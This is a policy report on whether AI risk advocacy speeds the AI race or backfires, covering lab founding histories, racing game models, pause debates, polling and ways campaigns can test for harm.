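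Demonstrations were enough to convince other buyers and governments that AI was powerful, without warnings from activists. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, wanted DeepMind after he saw its system play Atari video games, and Google bought the company for $650 million. In 2016, 200 million people watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and in 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

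The best American example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, though his case doesn't show advocacy backfiring, because he was recommending a race. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and urged the United States to get there before China. He then started an investment fund that bets on the AI boom. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. This doesn't show advocacy backfiring either, because the commission's main concern was competition with China.

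Warnings about AI don't seem to deter investors. Anthropic's share sale documents said that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and the sale was still the largest ever. Nobody knows whether the warning attracted any investors.

### Laboratories founded by worried people

When Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do, few investors were interested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of AI, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm gave DeepMind its first major investment, £1.4 million. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed that understanding the risks of AI made them uniquely able to protect the world from those risks.

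Yudkowsky's contacts did more than his warnings to help DeepMind get Thiel's investment. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and won his attention by talking about chess. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, adds that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012, AI had become too expensive and mainstream for him, and he refused to put in more money.

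In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding. The newsletter Smoking Robot presents the post as a reply to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming Altman and others for humanity's likely doom. Altman was in a good position to know why OpenAI's founders had become interested in AGI, but he also had a motive to needle a critic.

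Emails from the time are better evidence. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of them public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI email archives* collects both sets, which probably lean towards messages that helped one side or the other in court. On 25 May 2015, three months after publicly warning about superhuman machine intelligence, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

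A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory's mission be to create the first general AI, with safety as a central requirement. He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter on regulation. Altman suggested releasing it only once the laboratory was under way, so the founders put building ahead of advocacy.

Musk was afraid of Google in particular. At his birthday party that July he argued with Page, who looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing and the best winning. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk had also lost any influence over DeepMind when Google bought it.

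Fear of losing to DeepMind drove up OpenAI's spending. In November 2015 Musk told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff huge counter-offers, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

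OpenAI's founders also heard the objection that they might be making things worse. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents told Musk that sharing AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, but he did not discuss whether the lab should exist.

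Anthropic began as a reaction to OpenAI. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models and thought the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. He and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under very tight controls. In 2023 it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

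Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023 and registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of November 2026 accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticise the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Anthropic has long answered that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the front. OpenAI's founders had reasoned much the same way about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to be careful.

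### What would have been built anyway?

Companies were competing for AI talent before any of this. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students built a system that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton instead held an auction, in which Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. The researchers stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. Google, Microsoft and Baidu had obvious commercial reasons to bid, and OpenAI was not founded until three years later.

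Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Powerful AI would therefore have arrived in almost any plausible history, but it is unclear when.

OpenAI probably sped up AI development. *Book review* reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power and data, and fell behind as a result. OpenAI committed to building larger models. When it released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried out a rival chatbot. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to spend heavily on large models and release them to the public, which could have delayed today's systems by anywhere from a few months to several years.

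By 2022 OpenAI no longer needed fear of catastrophe as a reason to compete. That October, Altman told the board in an email that he wanted to beat rivals to releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the email, which became public in the 2026 trial.

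Worried founders may also have made the leading companies more careful, which would offset some of the harm of speeding up the race. But competition has weakened some of the safeguards they wanted. When DeepMind's founders sold to Google, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. By July 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all working with the military, as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

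Amodei's career suggests another limit on the warnings' effect, since many of the researchers at laboratories worried about AI risk would have been building AI somewhere else even without the warnings. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted in To Vima reports that OpenAI tried and failed to recruit him when it launched in 2015, and that he was working on AI at Google in 2016.

### Einstein, Szilard and the bomb

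The usual historical comparison is the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted it with colleagues, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It advised the government to speed up research and secure a supply of uranium. Szilard and Altman both reasoned that a dangerous technology was coming, that the wrong people might get it first, and that their own side should therefore build it.

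Einstein's letter to Roosevelt did less to speed up the bomb than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which initially spent only $6,000 on experiments. The American effort grew large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known that.

Szilard tried to slow the spread of knowledge as well. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes how physicists sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication. Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. AI companies tell the public far more than wartime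 physicists did, so activists would conceal even less by staying silent.

The comparison fails on the question of who is in danger. A country that built the first atomic bomb could expect to control it, whereas an AI that escaped human control would threaten its builders along with everyone else. Building first makes sense if the main danger is what a rival would do with AI, but much less sense if nobody could control it. Musk's emails are mostly about the danger from rivals, as when he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Warnings that whoever gets AI first will dominate everyone else are therefore probably more likely to start a race than warnings that nobody could control it.

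### When racing pays

Grace uses a simple game to show how the decision to race depends on the danger. Two countries each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one country builds and the world survives, that country takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that AI destroys everything, which costs each country 10 units. A country that builds alone can therefore expect:

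0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (−10 − 1) = −1

The table gives the average result for one country in each situation.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country builds | −6 | −1 |
| This country holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each country's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Two countries that trust each other can both stay out, but if either expects the other to build, both will.

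If we keep Grace's other numbers and vary the chance of destruction, a country does best to build whatever its rival does when that chance is below 45%, to hold back whatever its rival does when it is above 90%, and to copy its rival in between. Grace made up the stakes, and a real government would value extinction as far worse than losing 10 units, so the percentages mean little. But someone who believes the warnings about AI's power and dismisses the talk of extinction ends up below the lower threshold, where racing always looks right.

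Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety developers would give up to win. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team hates to lose, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

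Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But there is a cost, because with n teams it would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

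s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk is 50%. If worried people start a third team, each team's safety level falls to 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%. The table shows how much enmity affects the risk.

| Number of teams | Risk when enmity is 1 | Risk when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
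| 3 | 67% | 33% |

This gives some support to critics of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the model assumes that the new team is just like the others. Anthropic's founders would say that their team is different, and that a more careful competitor can raise everyone's standards. The model doesn't account for that, or for governments that punish carelessness.

In the model, more information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and by the same amount if both learn each other's. Advocates who publicise how far ahead the leading company is might therefore encourage its rivals to cut corners on safety. Rules like California's SB 53 are less worrying because a published safety plan doesn't have to reveal how strong a company's models are.

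Talk of an AI race may increase hostility by itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes governments and companies less willing to talk to each other and can start a race. They warned that developers in a race have reason to skimp on safety, and that the winner could gain a dangerous amount of power. They recommended describing AI as something countries could develop for the common good.

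Campaigners who say companies are "racing" to build superintelligence mean it as an accusation, but a defence official might hear that a contest is under way and someone will win it. Grace suspects that the idea of a race sticks in people's minds even when the incentives don't fit, because it is easier to picture two sides fighting than billions of people with mixed motives. Nobody seems to have tested whether describing AI as a race makes officials more willing to fund it.

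### Would a pause make things worse?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes the best-known case that winning a pause would itself backfire. She thinks a worldwide pause is very unlikely because every country has too much to gain by refusing to join or by cheating. Advocates would more probably get a pause in one or more Western countries. The least careful researchers would then work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead.

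Belrose's second argument is about what happens when the pause ends. She expected computer chips to keep improving in the meantime, because most pause proposals leave hardware research alone. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, then after ten years it has grown by:

2^(10 ÷ 2.5) = 2^4 = 16 times

Developers could use all the computing power built up during a pause at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this buildup a hardware overhang. AI would then improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually, leaving less time to notice and fix problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the same worry and adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so their rivals would catch up.

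Belrose also thinks safety researchers need powerful models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on, and she thinks much of their theorising misled them. She argues that even a worldwide pause would be a mistake, because any global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

Grace made the case for slowing down nine months before Belrose's essay, and anticipated several of these objections. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure to build it as irresistible, even though the world has often held back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have all avoided cloning humans,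 without needing a treaty. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

She also argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules often slow things down. She thinks even a short delay would be worthwhile, because safety research, politics and public opinion can all change a lot in a year.

Cloning is a weak comparison because it gives a state no military advantage. Nuclear weapons, which Grace also mentions, are closer. Treaties have limited their spread, but only after several countries had built them. Grace concedes that faster progress now might mean smoother progress later, and says she doesn't know of any analysis that settles the question.

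Belrose and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Belrose argues against a temporary halt by a few governments, while Grace defends anything that slows dangerous AI, including persuading researchers to work on something else, moving investment elsewhere and limiting the supply of chips. Some of those measures would have no end date when everyone resumes at once. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt, so Belrose's strongest points apply to it only if its campaign leads to a halt in a few countries instead.

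### Algorithms, China and the pause in 2026

Recent evidence makes the overhang look worse than Belrose expected, but for a different reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, more than extra computing power, have driven recent growth in AI's abilities. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), was that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose that a pause stopped companies from training their largest models for one year but that algorithms and chips kept improving at these rates:

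6 × 2^(1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 6 × 1.3 ≈ 8 times

By the end of the pause, developers could get about eight times as much out of the same budget, an improvement that would take seven and a half years with better chips alone. Without a pause, they would have gained the same improvement gradually, so the extra danger comes from its suddenness. Algorithms would also probably improve more slowly if the pause limited experiments, since Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

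Belrose predicted that companies would find loopholes in any definition of a "frontier" model, and Kaplan's figures support her prediction. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so a pause that copied the definition would have missed most of them. Advocates who want an effective pause would have to define frontier models by what they can do, which is harder to check than how much computing power was used to train them.

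A month's delay would also be more valuable now than when Belrose wrote, because it would hold back much more progress. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

The prospects for a worldwide agreement have improved slightly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The talks show that both governments are willing to discuss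 losing control of AI, which Belrose might not have expected, but neither has announced any limit on development, and a treaty to slow down is still a long way off.

A pause in the United States alone might also slow China down, because Chinese companies have trained their models partly on the output of American ones and would have nothing better to copy if American companies stopped releasing stronger models. This weakens the argument that a pause would simply let China catch up. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees this copying as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, although two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

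Chinese developers depend on American chips too. On 19 November 2026 a new US rule began to restrict their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The rule makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but it may make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

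## Which early signs show that advocacy is starting to backfire?

No single early sign can show that a campaign is backfiring, because most of the possible signs also appear when a campaign is working. The most useful sign is probably that the public's opinion of moderate and radical groups is falling at the same time, but nobody seems to measure this for AI. Opponents' spending and headlines about arrests are easier to see but are weaker evidence than they look.

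### What makes a sign useful

*Indicators* (2012), a Pherson Associates training presentation for law enforcement analysts, defines an indicator of an event as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the event was happening.

A useful sign has to appear before the damage, while the campaign can still change course. It should be rare in campaigns that are working, easy enough for a small group to check every month, and hard to fake or hide.

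Most candidate signs of backfire are unreliable because they are also common in successful campaigns. To find the unreliable ones, Pherson Associates suggest listing the possible futures side by side, rating how likely each sign is to appear in each future, and dropping the signs that fit several. The arrival of a new lobby group fails this test because opponents also organise against successful campaigns. Democracy Uprising's *How to make sure your disruptive protest helps your cause* makes a similar point about protests, which can help a cause while alienating some people and energising the opposition. Some campaigners even welcome resistance, as the title of Porter Magee's *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing* (2019) suggests.

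The table rates eight signs. The ratings are judgements based on past movements and experiments, since nobody has tested these signs on a large number of campaigns.

| Sign | How early it appears | Also common in successful campaigns? | Cheap to track? | Hard to fake or hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people identify with the movement while the issue becomes more salient | Days or weeks | Often | Needs a repeated poll | Yes |
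| Ratings of moderate groups fall with those of radical ones | Weeks | Rarely | Needs a repeated poll | Yes |
| A gap opens between the parties after their leaders speak | Months | Sometimes | Yes, from public polls | Yes |
| News coverage turns from demands to tactics | Days | Often | Yes | Partly |
| Opposing groups and money appear | Months | Usually | Yes, where donors must report | No, money can take hidden routes |
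| Officials stop meeting advocates or drop the word "safety" | Months | Rarely | Yes | Meetings yes, words no |
| Builders cite warnings as a reason to go faster | Years | Sometimes | Yes, if they do it in public | No |
| Calls for violence appear in a group's own channels | Days or months | Sometimes, as groups grow | Yes, for the group itself | No, outsiders can post them |

### What the polls show

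Many more Americans now see AI as a political priority. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI now ranks level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation at 61%.

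No public poll seems to ask regularly whether people identify with the AI safety movement, so it is unknown whether identification is falling. A fall would matter because movements without popular support are unlikely to grow, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of research on the activist's dilemma. But it would not prove a backfire, since in the British trial with climate news articles, identification fell while support for the policies rose slightly. A fall in both would be more worrying.

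Support for AI regulation has not fallen. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

AI risk advocates can't take credit for all of the growing hostility to the AI industry, because much of it was about data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, most of whom took part in both. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

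A poll that rated Stop AI, PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety together would show whether the radicals were harming the moderates. If all three ratings fell after a Stop AI blockade, its tactics would be hurting the moderates, whereas a fall in Stop AI's rating alone would mean the public distinguishes between the groups. No published poll seems to do this. The nearest substitute is a Navigator Research question about whom people trust to regulate AI. Respondents could pick three options, and 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. The poll took place six months after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, so the attack did not destroy trust in independent experts. But respondents may have been thinking of professors rather than advocacy groups, and without an earlier result for comparison, nobody can tell whether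 trust fell.

The gap between the parties is easier to follow, as long as the same pollster keeps asking the same question. In the first Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the second, 80% and 58% did. The change in the gap was:

(80 − 58) − (77 − 53) = 22 − 24 = −2 points

The margin of error on that change is about 10 points by a simple calculation. The true margin is smaller because most of the respondents were the same people, but a 2-point change is still compatible with no change. Both parties moved slightly towards the advocates' position.

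Ortutay and Sanders describe a September dispute between AI company leaders and President Trump over a slowdown. The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, so it can't show how voters reacted. In October, Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap of 13 points compared with Annenberg's 22. The different wording is a more likely explanation for the smaller gap than the parties moving closer together. Annenberg's next survey would be a better test of whether they have.

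Polls on which party handles AI better are even less stable. The September poll that Rothschild reported had Republicans slightly ahead, but a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Public opinion seldom moves that far in a week, so the difference probably comes from how the pollsters chose their samples and worded their questions.

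Other polls suggest that AI has not yet become one party's cause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, are both on the left, but left-wing voters alone could not make up 68%. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group.

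The risk of backfire is greater for groups that demand more than the public wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is compatible with safety tests and perhaps a pause, but not with Stop AI's permanent ban.

### What the headlines show

Campaigners can track press coverage by counting how many articles state their demand. Just Stop Oil's demand took fourteen months to fade from the Guardian's coverage of the group, so the group had time to notice and change its approach.

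In a small sample of four headlines about the AI protest outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, three mentioned the arrests. These were the headlines by Pho, KQED and Focal News, whose article was titled *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) did not. None of the four mentioned the protesters' demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

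The arrests attracted the attention, but readers who went past the headlines could still find out why people were protesting. Focal News put the demand in its summary, KQED's summary said that the protests were about AI risk, and Pho's first sentence was about the company's own talk of the end of the world. Four articles about one protest are too few to establish a trend, but campaigners can use them as a baseline for the next protest.

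Headlines about arrests also accompany successful protest. American police arrested civil rights marchers in large numbers, and the movement still won major laws.

Hostility on social media appears sooner than hostile press coverage, but it is harder to interpret. According to the University of Hamburg, a second study by Meyer and colleagues found that German protests that disrupted everyday life drew much stronger reactions on X and polarised users more. Right-wing users spread most of the insults. A surge of abuse may therefore mean only that existing opponents are more active, and a few people with many accounts could produce one deliberately. The university advises protesters to check regularly whether a tactic still has public support.

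### What opponents' money shows

American political committees must file campaign finance reports, so advocates can track much of their opponents' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept, analyses these reports, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and about 42% of that, or $21.3 million, went on the contest over Alex Bores. Some of what looks like industry money therefore helped the advocates' side.

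The industry then seemed to retreat. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races. Sledge reports that the committees were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked AI.

Less visible opposition is not always good news, though. Pherson Associates lists falling gang violence and fewer emergency calls among the signs that a single gang has taken over an area, since nobody is left to challenge it. It also warns that people under observation learn which indicators analysts use and adapt to them. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which can make the money harder to trace. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Advocates who watch only the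 well-known committees could therefore mistake hidden spending for a drop in opposition.

Of the warning signs, spending by opponents is the one that most often accompanies successful advocacy, as the record of climate lobbying suggests. It would be more worrying if the money came from people with nothing to lose from the advocates' bill, because that would suggest the campaign itself had offended them. Leading the Future's best-known donors are AI investors and an OpenAI executive, who already had a reason to spend.

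### What governments and companies do

Officials who have turned against a cause may stop answering emails from its advocates. British government departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, so anyone can check which groups ministers still meet. The US Congress has no general record of this kind, so groups there need to log how many of their meeting requests lawmakers accept. ControlAI has published its meetings with lawmakers, and its totals show no sign of declining access. But a list of meetings leaves out refusals, which would be the earlier sign.

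When governments drop the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, it looks like a clear warning. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British change was mostly about emphasis. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. If anything, that brought its work closer to AI risk advocates' concerns. The American change was more hostile. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the new centre kept the job of testing models for dangers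 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

AI risk advocacy is not the most likely cause of either change. President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain announced its new name three days later. Lutnick's complaint suggests that "safety" had become associated with arguments over online speech, which are much older than the campaign to prevent extinction. At most, advocates were hurt by using the same word as a more divisive cause.

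Names are easy to change, so budgets, staff and legal powers are better evidence of what a government thinks. The new names do not seem to have reduced public demand for oversight. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test of AI developers.

The hardest sign to catch in time is a company or government citing warnings about AI as a reason to build it faster. Sam Altman made that argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, but the public read it only years later, after a lawsuit, when OpenAI was already the leading AI developer.

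Public statements are now mostly evidence against a backfire. Company leaders who cite the danger are asking for a slowdown, and Trump's objection to one is about China, not about losing control of AI. Pho treats Anthropic's warning of catastrophe as part of its pitch to investors. However, American companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, so a warning in their share-offering documents is weak evidence that fear attracts investors. A statement that AI is too dangerous to let a rival build it first would be stronger evidence of a backfire, though a company that wanted to race anyway could use it as an excuse.

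### What happens in a group's own channels

Calls for violence are the one sign advocates can see before anyone else. The alleged threat to OpenAI's staff came nearly five months before the attack on Altman's home, and moderators at both Stop AI and PauseAI had already cautioned the man accused of that attack.

These signs appeared early, but they could not have identified the attacker. If moderators of a server with 10,000 members flagged the one person who will attack somebody and 1% of everyone else, their list would include about 100 harmless people. An opponent could also join an open server and post threats to embarrass the group.

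A growing group will see more violent messages even if its members are as peaceful as ever, so moderators should track how many messages per thousand are violent. A rising rate would be a reason to act even if nobody is planning an attack, because the messages could do damage as soon as a journalist found them.

### Why one sign is not enough

Suppose that 10% of campaigns backfire, and that a certain sign appears in 70% of those and in 20% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good sign. Of 1,000 campaigns, 100 backfire and 70 of them show the sign. The other 900 do not backfire, but 180 of them show it too. The chance that a campaign with the sign is backfiring is therefore:

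70 ÷ (70 + 180) = 28%

The chance that the campaign is backfiring has nearly tripled, but it probably still isn't. Someone who considered only that the sign appears in 70% of backfires would greatly overestimate that chance.

Now suppose that the campaign also shows a second sign that is just as good and independent of the first. Both signs appear in 49 of the 100 campaigns that backfire (70% of 70) and in 36 of the other 900 (20% of 180):

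49 ÷ (49 + 36) ≈ 58%

Two signs are independent in this sense if having one makes the other no more likely, both among campaigns that backfire and among those that don't. Real signs often aren't independent. One televised arrest could turn headlines toward tactics and lower every group's ratings in the same week. If the second sign always came with the first, seeing both would leave the chance of backfire at 28%. A campaign should therefore choose signs with different causes, such as opinion ratings and the share of meeting requests that lawmakers accept.

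The chance that a campaign showing one sign is backfiring also depends on how common backfire is. If 2% of campaigns backfired, that chance would be about 7%, and if 30% did, it would be 60%. Nobody knows the rate for AI risk advocacy, but clear cases are rare in the history of other movements, which is a reason to start with a low estimate.

Watching more signs creates another problem. If a campaign tracks eight independent signs and is not backfiring, the chance that at least one will appear anyway is:

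1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%

A critic who looks for any one of the eight signs will nearly always find at least one. Missing signs are evidence too. With these numbers, a healthy campaign would show 1.6 of the eight signs on average, and a backfiring one would show 5.6.

Economists have tried to build a similar warning system for currency crises. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart treat an indicator as a warning when it passes a threshold, which they set to balance false alarms against missed crises. A warning means a crisis may follow within 24 months. One way to judge an indicator is to divide its rate of false alarms by the rate at which it catches real crises. An invented sign with a false alarm rate of 0.2 and a catch rate of 0.7 scores 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29. A sign that scored 1 would be worthless, because it would give false alarms at the same rate as it caught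 real crises. Even with many past crises to learn from, the method gives a lot of false alarms and cannot predict exact timing, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*.

AI risk groups have no such record to learn from, so their thresholds will be guesses. They should still write them down before a campaign starts. Otherwise, organisers will take hostile headlines as proof of impact or failure depending on whether they already favoured blockades.

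How strong a sign needs to be depends on what the group would do about it. If a sign has a 28% chance of being right, cancelling a campaign because of it would be a mistake 72% of the time, but postponing the next blockade while the group runs a test does little harm. A call for violence justifies action at a much lower probability, because banning one person from a server does almost no harm and a single attack could damage the whole movement.

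## How can a campaign test whether it is doing harm?

A campaign can test for harm by comparing people who have seen its message or protest with similar people who have not. The most reliable way is a randomised experiment before launch, but it must be large to rule out modest harm. Opinion surveys cannot show how lobbyists, ministers or rival AI developers will react.

### Testing before launch

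In a randomised test, a computer assigns people by chance to see either the campaign's message or something unrelated. The two groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the message or from luck.

A test for harm should measure support for the policy, identification with the movement, opinions of allied groups, and a real action such as signing a petition. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a French survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people, is a good model for groups choosing between tactics. It compared a control condition with four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, and damage to infrastructure. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement and for climate policies. This result is worse than the one Kenward and Vandeweerdt found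 in Britain, perhaps because British readers saw real articles, mostly about a group they already knew.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure a real action. Of the 14,779 British adults recruited, some talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, and others talked to one about a neutral topic. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed the petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

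The conversation strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. With only eight strategies, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two outcomes, but a campaign would be unwise to measure only one and assume the other follows the same pattern.

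Signatures on a petition for the campaign's own cause don't show how many people the message has driven to act against that cause. Offering an opposing petition as well would let the campaign count them.

Researchers should ask about party and existing views before showing the message, because an average can hide opposite reactions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The campaign should also state in advance which groups it will compare. If it checks ten groups and the message affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to react.

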